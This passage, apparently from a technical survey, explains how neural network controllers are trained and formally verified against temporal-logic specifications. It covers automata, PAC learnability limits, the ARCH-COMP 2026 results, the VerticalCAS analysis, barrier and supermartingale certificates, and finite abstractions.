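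The standard remedy is to translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trajectory's labels one by one and changes state as it goes. The corridor task needs four states:

| Automaton state | Robot at A | Robot at B | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | Waiting for B | Failure | No change |
| Waiting for B | No change | Success | No change |
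| Success | No change | No change | No change |
| Failure | No change | No change | No change |

The engineer adds the automaton's current state to the network's input, so the network can learn to go left while the automaton is waiting for A and right while it is waiting for B. Pairs of plant state and automaton state form a larger Markov decision process called the product, in which a memoryless policy is enough. The engineer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to use the product, because one can run the plant and the automaton side by side and record both states, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*.

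Every LTL formula has an automaton of this general kind. When a task never ends, such as returning to the charger again and again, no state can represent final success, so a Büchi automaton marks some states as accepting, and a trajectory satisfies the formula if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. In the two-office example of Manganaris and colleagues, the automaton returns to its accepting state each time the robot has visited both offices.

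For the robot on the square, the automaton must count 16 steps and record whether the robot has already been in the goal. That takes at most 35 states, two for each of the 17 time steps and one for failure. The network in NNSynth receives the time step but not whether the robot has been in the goal. The time step is enough for Sun and Shoukry's algorithm because it stops each run at the goal. But under $\varphi$ as they wrote it, a robot that has been to the goal need only avoid the obstacle, while one at the same place and time that hasn't must still take risks to reach the goal.

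Alur and colleagues describe the method that most of the field follows: build the automaton, form the product, attach rewards to the automaton's accepting states and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. In one reward design, every visit to an accepting state ends the run as a success with a small probability $1-\lambda$, and the learner maximises the chance that this ever happens. A robot that keeps returning to accepting states will eventually succeed, but one that visits a few times and then stops may succeed too. The best policy under this reward is also best for the formula if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice people pick a large default value and hope that it suffices. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which proposes a more flexible product and reward,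 still calls defining a suitable reward "a crucial obstacle".

### What a finite sample cannot settle

Even if the designer has solved these problems and the learner can use any method, the learner still has to discover how an unknown environment behaves by sampling it. The usual standard for success is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure rate $\delta$, and after $N$ samples the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. $N$ may grow polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but it may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

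Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning it has a fixed horizon. For any other formula, no algorithm can give the guarantee in all environments, even one that can choose which state and action to sample next instead of following trajectories.

Their proof compares two environments. In both, the robot starts in state $g$ and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 moves it to state $h$ with probability $p$, action 2 moves it to state $q$ with probability $p$, and otherwise it stays in $g$. The second environment is identical except that the two actions are swapped. The robot can't leave $h$ or $q$. The task, $\mathsf{F}\,h$, is to eventually reach $h$. Always choosing the action that can lead to $h$ satisfies the task with probability one, and always choosing the other satisfies it with probability zero.

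Until the robot leaves $g$, the samples look the same in both environments. Let $p$ be 0.00000001 and give the learner a million samples. The chance that it sees even one decisive transition is at most

$$1-(1-10^{-8})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00995,$$

or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases it has to guess, and any rule for guessing is right at most half the time in at least one of the two environments. In that environment, its overall chance of returning a near-optimal policy is therefore at most about 50.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a lower bound on the number of samples:

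$$N\geq\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For a 90 per cent chance of success ($\delta=0.1$), the learner needs at least 161 million samples. If $p$ is a hundred times smaller, it needs 16 billion. No $N$ fixed in advance is large enough for every $p$.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the task is to reach $h$ within 16 steps, the best policy succeeds with a probability of about 0.00000016 and the worst with a probability of zero. A learner that misses the rare transition and guesses wrongly is still within any sensible $\varepsilon$ of the best. Only an unlimited horizon can turn a difference of one in a hundred million per step into one between certain success and certain failure. To cover every formula with an unlimited horizon, Yang and colleagues show that each has a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times before some later event changes whether the formula is satisfied.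 They build the two environments so that the robot produces this pattern while it waits in $g$.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety formulas and attribute it to a lack of robustness. If an action keeps the robot in a safe state with probability exactly 1, repeating it forever satisfies "always safe" with probability 1. If the true probability is 0.999999999 and the robot can't return once it leaves, the probability of satisfying the formula is zero. A model estimated from data can be this close to the truth and still lead to the worst available policy.

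Small errors in estimated transition probabilities have small effects over a limited number of steps. Perez and colleagues show that if each estimate is within $\alpha$ of the true probability, the estimated chance of reaching a given state within $T$ steps falls short of the true chance by at most $\alpha NT$, where $N$ is now the number of states. With 400 states, 16 steps and errors of at most one in a million, the shortfall is at most 0.0064.

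Yang and colleagues also checked whether published algorithms behave as the theorem predicts. They ran several on the two-environment problem, using five values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and sample counts between 10 and 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability. For every $p$, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but it took many more samples to reach 0.9 when $p$ was smaller. So someone who doesn't know $p$ can't tell from the sample count whether an algorithm has finished learning.

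The robot on the square falls on the learnable side, since $\varphi$ is settled by step 16, but the theorem is of limited help here. Its positive half assumes finitely many states and actions and relies on an algorithm with a proven sample bound, whereas Sun and Shoukry's network controls a robot on a continuous square. It also guarantees only a policy close to the best one. If no policy can satisfy the formula more than 60 per cent of the time, a near-optimal one may succeed just under 60 per cent of the time, and an engineer who needs 99 per cent still has to find out the policy's actual success rate.

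### What extra knowledge buys

Perez and colleagues regain a PAC guarantee for all LTL formulas by giving the learner one more number, the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$. Any policy in a finite environment eventually takes the robot into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. $T$ is long enough that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a trajectory of $T$ steps has visited every state in such a set twice. The learner can then tell from $T$ steps what will happen forever. In the two-environment example with $p=0.00000001$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, $T$ is about 300 million, so anyone who knows $T$ already knows roughly how rare the decisive transition is.

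Their algorithm keeps a table of estimated transition probabilities. It treats any state-action pair tried fewer than $k$ times as leading straight to success, computes the best policy for the table and follows it for $T$ steps. This optimism draws the robot towards pairs it has rarely tried. The algorithm stops when every pair that its current policy can reach within $T$ steps has been tried at least $k$ times. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best.

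Perez and colleagues tested it on a small grid where the robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, $T$ was 19, and they chose $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$. With these values, their formula for $k$ requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The run took about 40 minutes and guaranteed a policy within 0.3 of the best satisfaction probability. Every policy they obtained was optimal, so the formula probably requires far more samples than are needed in practice.

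An engineer who doesn't know $T$ may know the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment, and Perez and colleagues give a formula that converts this probability into an upper bound on $T$. The bound is extremely loose. On their grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value of $T$ is 19.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs no prior knowledge because it guesses a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. At stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that this bound is $1/2^k$ and sets both the allowed error and the allowed failure rate to $1/2^k$. The guess is eventually correct, and every stage from then on has a valid PAC guarantee. Once the allowed error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy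 that meets the guarantee must be optimal. The failure rates have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

This is stronger than the earlier result of Le and colleagues, who proved only that the satisfaction probability approaches the optimum in the limit. But the learner cannot tell when it has reached the optimum. If the smallest transition probability is 0.00000001, the guess first becomes correct at stage 27, but the learner cannot distinguish stage 27 from stage 26 using its samples, so an engineer who stops training at a given point has no guarantee for the resulting policy.

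Another option is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the trajectory can change the score by at most $\varepsilon$. They prove that all such objectives are learnable, and that the learner needs only finite computation if a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy. Discounted reward is uniformly continuous. For example, with $\gamma=0.95$ and a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, whatever happens after step 90 changes the score by less than 0.01. So are reward machines, which attach discounted rewards to the transitions of an automaton, and two discounted objectives that other researchers designed to resemble LTL.

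"Eventually reach the goal" doesn't qualify, because the score can jump from 0 to 1 at any step, however late. A learner can have a guarantee for the discounted substitute, but the substitute agrees with the formula only if its discount suits the environment, which again depends on the unknown transition probabilities. It is usually more honest to compromise by adding a deadline. A robot that must "eventually" reach the ward generally has limited battery life and a shift that ends, and the formula may as well include those limits.

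### Training on formulas in practice

Some recent methods train a single network to follow many formulas, including ones not seen in training. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, whose network is trained on single, randomly drawn tasks of the form "reach this, avoid that". Given a formula, GenZ-LTL translates it into a Büchi automaton, tracks the automaton's state as the robot moves and passes the network one subgoal at a time. In the corridor, the network would receive "reach A, avoid B" and then "reach B". If the robot fails to complete a subgoal in a reasonable time, the system tries another. Because it commits to one subgoal at a time, it can run out of subgoals to try even when a different order would have satisfied the formula.

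GenZ-LTL treats the "avoid" part separately from the reward. Alongside the policy, it learns to estimate the worst future violation from each state, and training lowers that estimate to a safe level before optimizing for the goal. This addresses the problem of the two buildings, because the designer no longer has to set a single trade-off between collisions and speed. But the estimate comes from samples, so it can be wrong, and if it is, nothing blocks a dangerous action at run time.

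*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods on a grid of letters, a plane with coloured zones and a simulated robot arm. The table shows the percentage of runs that satisfied finite-horizon formulas. The first figure in each cell is for formulas like those in training, and the second is for unfamiliar, mostly longer ones.

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
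|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 / 1 | 58 / 4 | 37 / 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 / 66 | 85 / 63 | 90 / 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 / 79 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83 / 70 | 84 / 71 | 98 / 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 94 | 98 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

The benchmark and the winning method come from the same team, which is a reason to wait for an independent comparison before trusting the ranking. The drop in performance on unfamiliar formulas is more informative than the ranking. On the coloured zones, LTL2Action, which gives the network an encoding of the whole remaining formula, fell from 58 per cent on familiar formulas to 4 per cent on unfamiliar ones. All five methods use the formula to guide the robot, so a network can receive the specification as an input and still fail to carry it out.

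Tasks with no end were harder. On the coloured zones, when the robot had to keep visiting two regions and never enter two others, GCRL-LTL entered a forbidden region in 46 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 34 per cent and GenZ-LTL in 4 per cent. Any test run is finite, and a longer one can only add violations. If GenZ-LTL's violations come at a steady rate, runs ten times as long would fail about a third of the time.

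GenZ-LTL's success rate on finite-horizon formulas fell to between 69 and 80 per cent when a group of agents had to share a task. This was a severe test, because the networks had trained only as single agents, but the drop shows how much a measured success rate depends on the test conditions.

None of these results conflicts with the theorem of Yang and colleagues. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on samples alone when the formula has no horizon and nothing is assumed about the environment. A learned policy may still be excellent, and a learner that guesses in the two-environment problem is right half the time. The theorem also does not apply when an engineer has a model of the environment. With the transition probabilities of those two environments, the engineer can see which action leads to $h$, however small $p$ is, and can calculate the satisfaction probability of any policy the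 learner returns.

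## Can the trained network be proved correct as it stands?

Once training stops, the network is a fixed formula that turns a state into an action, so an engineer with a model of the plant can try to prove that the closed loop meets its specification. If the proof succeeds, the network can serve directly as the controller, whatever its training left out, and Sun and Shoukry's "can not" claim no longer applies. The guarantee covers only the plant model, starting states and time span that the proof assumed.

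Proving the trained network correct requires a sound method, one that never declares a system correct when its model can violate the specification. A sound method may still fail to prove that a correct system is correct, and such failures cause much of the difficulty in this field.

### Following a set of states

A simulation follows one trajectory at a time, and no number of simulations can cover every point of a continuous region. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states instead:

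1. Take the set $X_0$ of all permitted starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs over $X_0$. This gives a set that includes every action the network can choose there.
3. Put these states and actions through the plant model, together with every permitted disturbance, to get a set $X_1$ that contains all possible next states.
4. Repeat from $X_1$ until the horizon.

If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, no trajectory can enter it. If one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal, every trajectory is in the goal at that step. Tools for continuous-time plants also enclose the states between steps, so they would detect a robot clipping the corner of an obstacle between samples.

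The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones. If the enlarged set misses the obstacle, the true set does too, so the method remains sound. If the enlarged set touches the obstacle, there may be a real violation, or the overlap may be due only to the enlargement. Tools therefore also search for a violating trajectory by simulation, a form of testing called falsification. If they find neither a proof nor a violation, they report "unknown".

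Step 2 is hard even for small networks. In the most common type, each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it is off when $z$ is negative and on when $z$ is positive. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But a network with 20 neurons has $2^{20}$ patterns, about a million, and one with 128 has about $3\times 10^{38}$. Many of these patterns never occur, but a checker has to find out which. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe network verification as NP-complete. Confirming that a given input breaks a requirement is quick, but no known algorithm can always find such an input, or rule it out, in a time that stays manageable as networks grow.

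Many tools save time by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines and passing these bounds from layer to layer. For example, if $z$ lies between $-1$ and 3, then $\max(0,z)$ lies between 0 and $0.75(z+1)$. Every neuron that might be either on or off makes the bounds looser.

### How a correct controller comes back "unknown"

Combining the network with the plant can introduce more slack. For example, with the plant $x(t+1)=x(t)+u(t)$ and the controller $u=-0.5x$, the next state is $0.5x$, so the interval $[-1,1]$ shrinks to $[-0.5,0.5]$ after one step and to about $[-0.001,0.001]$ after ten.

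Now suppose a tool bounds $x$ and $u$ separately. It finds that $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5,0.5]$, and adding the two gives $[-1.5,1.5]$. That interval allows for $x=1$ together with $u=0.5$, although the controller would choose $-0.5$ there. The computed interval grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it is

$$[-1.5^{10},\,1.5^{10}]\approx[-58,\,58].$$

If the specification forbids $|x|>2$, the tool loses the proof at the second step, even though no trajectory ever leaves $[-1,1]$.

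The remedy is to track how $u$ depends on $x$. If the tool can show that $u$ is always within 0.05 of $-0.5x$, then the next state is within 0.05 of $0.5x$, and the computed interval shrinks towards $[-0.1,0.1]$. Straight-line bounds capture this dependence, but they become looser as the set gets larger, and they can be too loose to help if the network's output bends sharply.

Another remedy is to split the starting set and analyse each piece. With separate bounds, the width of a piece still grows by half at every step, while its centre moves towards zero. For every piece to be at most 0.2 wide after ten steps, the tool would have to split the starting set into 577 pieces. With six state variables of this kind, it would need $577^6$ pieces, or about $4\times 10^{16}$.

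The slack from each control step accumulates, so a controller that acts more often is harder to verify. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that this is awkward, because acting more often usually improves control. In earlier work on an aircraft steering along a taxiway, raising the update rate shrank the region that the analysis could prove safe.

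### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. The 2026 category for neural network controllers had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The controllers came from ordinary training methods, such as behaviour cloning for the pendulums and the airplane, and reinforcement learning for the spacecraft. The table describes five of the benchmarks.

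| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Starting set | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle car | 4 | 1 of 500 neurons | position within a square 0.05 wide | 10 s, 50 control steps |
| Navigation robot | 4 | 2 of 64 | position within a square 0.2 wide | 6 s, 30 steps |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | position within a square 36 wide | 40 s, 40 steps |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | positions and velocities within ±0.4 | 5 s, 50 steps |
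| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | each variable within a range of 0.01 | 3 s, 30 steps |

No network in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Several of the starting sets are also tiny. For example, the unicycle car has to drive more than ten units to its goal, but the proof covers a starting square only 0.05 units wide.

Not every tool attempted every instance. Sasaki and colleagues list these results:

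| Tool | Verified | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA finished 19 of its 23 instances in under ten seconds each. Its 14 proofs include one for a cart that balances a pole, but that proof succeeded only after CORA's developers cut each side of the starting set to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume across four state variables. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the analysis has to cover 500 steps.

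A verifier can return "unknown" for a controller that meets its specification. The double pendulum benchmark has two controllers, and CORA could not determine whether the one labelled "less robust" meets its specification. JuliaReach proved that it does in 14 minutes by splitting the starting set into 72 pieces, and CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds with 225 pieces. The controller labelled "more robust" had a tighter specification and violated it.

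CORA and JuliaReach both failed to prove that the spacecraft controller meets its specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the docking target. The limit is nonlinear, which makes it hard for the tools to handle. Simulated runs appeared to satisfy it, but the sets CORA computed grew too large for a proof. JuliaReach found a proof when the range of starting velocities was halved.

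A verdict also depends on details of the closed loop that are easy to overlook. Three tools verified the single pendulum with a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that act continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification, because from one corner of the starting set the pendulum reaches the safe range too late. (The immrax entry for attitude control is unreliable, since the table lists a violation and the text describes a proof.)

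These counts are not a failure rate for trained networks, because the organisers chose the benchmarks, kept the same 12 as the year before, and knew that some controllers violate their specifications. One system, VerticalCAS, also accounts for eight of CORA's 23 instances and five of its seven refutations.

### Collision avoidance in the air

VerticalCAS is based on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Once a second, it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend". VerticalCAS consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The network for the previous advisory receives the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft lose their horizontal separation. It scores the nine advisories, and VerticalCAS issues the one with the highest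 score.

In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other and is descending. The two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. Their altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. Most advisories leave the pilot a choice of accelerations, so the tools model either a pilot who always picks the middle one or a pilot who always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA's eight results are below, and CROWN-Reach's were the same.

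| Descent rate at the start | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | verified | verified |
| 22.5 feet per second | verified | refuted |
| 25.5 feet per second | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 feet per second | refuted | refuted |

Five violations in eight instances looks like a damning result for the networks, but four of the five were unavoidable. The strongest climb that any advisory allows is a third of gravity, or 10.73 feet per second squared. If an aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and pulls up this hard from the first moment, its height above the other after two seconds is

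$$129-2\times 25.5+\tfrac12\times 10.73\times 2^2\approx 99.5\ \text{feet}.$$

At 28.5 feet per second, even a starting separation of 133 feet leads to a separation of 97.5 feet. No controller could have met the requirement in these four instances. The remaining violation, at 22.5 feet per second with the unhelpful pilot, may well have been caused by the networks. If they had immediately selected the strongest climb, the aircraft would have stayed more than 105 feet apart.

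The violations are also not near mid-air collisions, which Sasaki and colleagues define as separations of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The benchmark checks only the altitudes, and its ten steps end 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A refutation reliably shows that the specification as written is violated, but someone still has to ask whether that specification expresses what matters and whether any controller could meet it.

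### Training a network that is easier to prove

The navigation task resembles that of the robot on the square. A robot starts near $(3,3)$ and must be in a goal region around the origin after six seconds. An obstacle covering $[1,2]\times[1,2]$ blocks the straight path. The organisers supplied two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained the first with standard reinforcement learning and the second with set-based training, which replaces each training state with a small set of states around it and updates the weights using the network's outputs over the whole set.

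Both controllers are correct, but the network trained on sets is easier to verify than the standard one. CORA needed 2.3 seconds for the network trained on sets, and 411.6 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard network. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 25 pieces for the network trained on sets and took 22 seconds, while the standard network required 640 pieces and 135 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the network trained on sets.

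The likely reason is that set-based training favours networks whose output changes little across a small set, which keeps the computed bounds tight. This matters for Sun and Shoukry's claim because an engineer can make the proof easier while training the network. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks on one task, so the 180-fold difference in CORA's times may not hold for other problems.

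### Working backwards from the goal

Forward analysis accumulates slack with every step, so the last few steps tend to be the least precise. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaces those steps with an analysis that works backward from the goal.

Suppose the goal is $[-0.1,0.1]$ in the plant whose state halves at every step. Every state in $[-0.2,0.2]$ reaches the goal in one step, and every state in $[-0.8,0.8]$ reaches it in three. A forward analysis from $[-1,1]$ can therefore stop after one step, at $[-0.5,0.5]$, instead of continuing until its interval fits inside the goal, because $[-0.5,0.5]$ lies inside $[-0.8,0.8]$.

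With disturbances, the backward set for the goal may contain only states from which every disturbance leads into the goal, so the tool must not overestimate it. The backward set for the unsafe region must include every state from which some disturbance can lead there, so the tool must not underestimate it. Both sets take a lot of computation, because the tool has to work out which inputs of the network could have produced a given output. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use only a few backward steps. For the unicycle car, they take 47 steps forwards and three backwards.

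They trained networks to imitate a planning controller on three of the competition's problems. The networks had half, the same and double the number of neurons in the original controllers. The table gives the verification times in seconds for the largest networks.

| Problem | Forward only, both properties | Combined, reaching the goal | Combined, avoiding the unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating cart | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
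| Unicycle car | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

A single forward run is enough to decide both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the other two columns. By that comparison, the combined method is 3.7 times as fast for the unicycle car, about half as fast for attitude control and much slower for the oscillating cart, which was already an easy case.

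### Proofs without a horizon

All these proofs stop at a fixed number of steps. To prove that a system stays safe forever, engineers look for a certificate, a function of the state whose properties imply the specification. For safety, the usual certificate is a barrier function $B$. In discrete time it must satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x)\geq 0$ at every starting state;
- $B(x)<0$ at every unsafe state;
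- whenever $B(x)\geq 0$, the next state $x'$ also has $B(x')\geq 0$.

The system starts where $B$ is not negative and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the plant whose state halves at every step, starting in $[-1,1]$, the function $B(x)=1-x^2$ works because $B(x')=1-0.25x^2$ is positive whenever $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$. The third condition covers only one step, so slack doesn't accumulate over time. However, it must hold at every state where $B\geq 0$, usually a much larger region than the narrow tube of states that a reachability analysis follows.

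Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derived such a condition by hand for a car following another in a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The following car keeps one condition true at all times: if the car in front braked as hard as it can and the following car braked at once with the weakest braking it can count on, the two would stop without touching. From this condition, Prebet and colleagues worked out which accelerations are safe in each state.

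Suppose both cars are 5 metres long, drive at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The following car chooses a new action at least once a second. Braking is then safe if the cars' centres are more than 5 metres apart. Coasting requires more than 25 metres, and accelerating at 5 metres per second squared requires more than 50. A controller that always picks a safe action never causes a collision, however long the trip.

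The theorem covers a family of controllers. The guarantee applies to a network if it picks a safe action in every state that satisfies the braking condition, and checking this doesn't require simulating the road over time. Prebet and colleagues trained two networks to choose between braking, coasting and accelerating, and both failed the check.

For the first network, the verifier returned 14,917 regions of states containing unsafe choices. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Front cars rarely braked hard in the training simulator, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

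Prebet and colleagues then changed the simulator so that cars often made emergency stops, and trained a smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. The verifier still found 11,059 regions with unsafe choices, and simulations from them produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. In 40 of the simulated cases, the car crashed even if it braked at once, which Prebet and colleagues attribute to the simulator's coarse time steps. The network was responsible for nearly all the other crashes. This is good evidence for Sun and Shoukry's caution, because the network was unsafe even after training on emergency stops and passing 1,000 tests of them.

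### Learning the certificate

Few systems are simple enough for an engineer to write down a certificate by hand. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train a second neural network as the certificate. A learner adjusts this network until it satisfies the conditions at a finite set of sample states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and retrains the network. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid for the whole region, even though the learner used only samples.

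The loop may never finish finding a certificate, but that doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because the certificate network may be too small or the verifier too slow. Some tools avoid this problem by training the controller and the certificate together, so that the controller can change until a proof exists. This is often sensible, but the proof is then about a different controller from the one the engineer started with.

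Checking the conditions is the slow part. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, speed it up by applying straight-line bounds to the certificate network and its slope. In continuous time, for a plant $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, their main condition is

$$\nabla B(x)\,f(x)+\max_{u}\,\nabla B(x)\,g(x)\,u+\alpha B(x)\geq 0 .$$

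The first two terms give the rate at which $B$ changes under the best available action. Because the constant $\alpha$ is positive, $B$ may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never becomes negative.

Their method verified one certificate with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, took 635 seconds. It verified their largest certificate, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. Verification time does not depend on size alone, since another certificate with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and required three million regions.

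Because the condition takes a maximum over $u$, these results prove that some safe action exists in each state, but not that a trained controller chooses one. This is what an engineer needs to build a filter that corrects a controller while it runs. Verifying a given network $\pi$ would require replacing the maximum with the action $\pi(x)$, and the verifier would then have to bound two networks at once.

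### Noise and longer formulas

With unbounded noise, no region is perfectly safe, so the certificate has to deliver a probability. The tool for this is the supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. For reaching a target without first entering an unsafe set, Žikelić and colleagues use a function $V$ that is never negative and satisfies three further conditions:

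- $V(x)\leq 1$ at every starting state;
- $V(x)\geq \frac{1}{1-p}$ at every unsafe state;
- outside the target, wherever $V(x)\leq\frac{1}{1-p}$, the expected value of $V$ at the next step is lower than $V(x)$ by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays games that are fair or worse, and cannot go into debt. The gambler's chance of ever holding 100 dollars is at most 1 per cent, since otherwise the expected holdings would exceed the original dollar. With $p=0.99$, an unsafe state corresponds to holding 100 dollars, so the probability that the system enters an unsafe state before reaching the target is at most 1 per cent. The system also can't stay outside both the unsafe set and the target set forever, because $V$ would have to keep falling on average and it can't go below zero.

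Suppose the halving plant also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The system starts in $[-1,1]$, the target is $[-0.7,0.7]$, and states with $|x|\geq 10$ are unsafe. The function $V(x)=x^2$ is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in the unsafe set. Its expected next value is $0.25x^2+0.25$, which is lower than $x^2$ by more than 0.11 everywhere outside the target. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 99 per cent from every start. A certificate's lower bound can be loose. Here the true probability is far closer to one, since only extremely large noise could carry the state from 1 to 10.

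Abate also describes certificates for general temporal-logic formulas. Each certificate is a function of the plant's state and the state of the formula's automaton. The construction uses a Streett automaton, whose acceptance condition consists of pairs of sets. A trajectory that visits the first set of a pair infinitely often must also visit the second infinitely often. For each pair, the certificate must fall on average by a fixed amount in the first set, may rise by a limited amount in the second, and must not rise on average anywhere else. For example, if a robot must keep returning to its charger, the certificate falls while the robot is away and may rise only at the charger. Because the certificate can't fall forever, the robot must keep coming back. These proofs work even for formulas with no horizon, because the verifier has a model of the plant and doesn't rely on samples alone.

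All the networks in this work are small compared with the camera-driven policies used for robot manipulation. Images also make proofs harder, because nobody has a formula for every picture a camera might take. In the taxiing example, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues follow earlier work that replaces the camera with a second network, which generates a greyscale picture of 8 by 16 pixels from the aircraft's position and heading. A proof about that system covers the pictures the generator can produce, which may differ from those a real camera would take.

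The network that Sun and Shoukry trained for the robot on the square is small enough for these tools, but the robot's unbounded noise rules out a worst-case proof. Capping the noise at two standard deviations would not help, because a single step could still push the robot 1.73 units off in each direction, and the goal extends only 1 unit from its centre. An engineer could instead bound the satisfaction probability with a supermartingale or compute it by dividing the square into cells. Abate favours certificates such as supermartingales partly because the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of state variables, but this robot has only two, so the number stays manageable.

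## How are a network's actions turned into a verified controller?

A proof about a trained network can only show whether the actions it already outputs meet the specification. If the plant had finitely many states, an engineer with a model of it could compute the best action for each state. Sun and Shoukry's NNSynth divides the state space into cells to make this computation possible, and uses a trained network to select which actions to try in each cell. The computation also works without a network, but more slowly.

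### From a square to a finite model

A finite abstraction is a model with finitely many states that stands in for the continuous plant. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, describe the standard construction. For the robot on the square, with Sun and Shoukry's grid, it goes as follows:

1. Divide the square into cells with sides of 0.5. This gives 40 × 40, or 1,600 cells.
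2. List the candidate actions. At a spacing of 0.1, $u_1$ and $u_2$ can each take 21 values, which gives 441 actions.
3. For every cell and every action, put the centre of the cell through the plant model and compute the probability of landing in each cell at the next step.

The result is a Markov decision process with 1,600 states and 441 actions. One extra state can represent everything outside the square, and a robot that enters it has failed.

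The third step uses the probabilities computed at a cell's centre for every point in the cell. Suppose an action would carry the robot from the centre of its cell to the centre of the goal if there were no noise. With noise, each coordinate ends up inside the goal with probability 0.752, so the robot lands in the goal with probability $0.752^2\approx0.565$. From a corner of the same cell, the noise-free endpoint is 0.25 away from the goal's centre in each coordinate, and the probability drops to 0.536, but the abstraction still uses 0.565.

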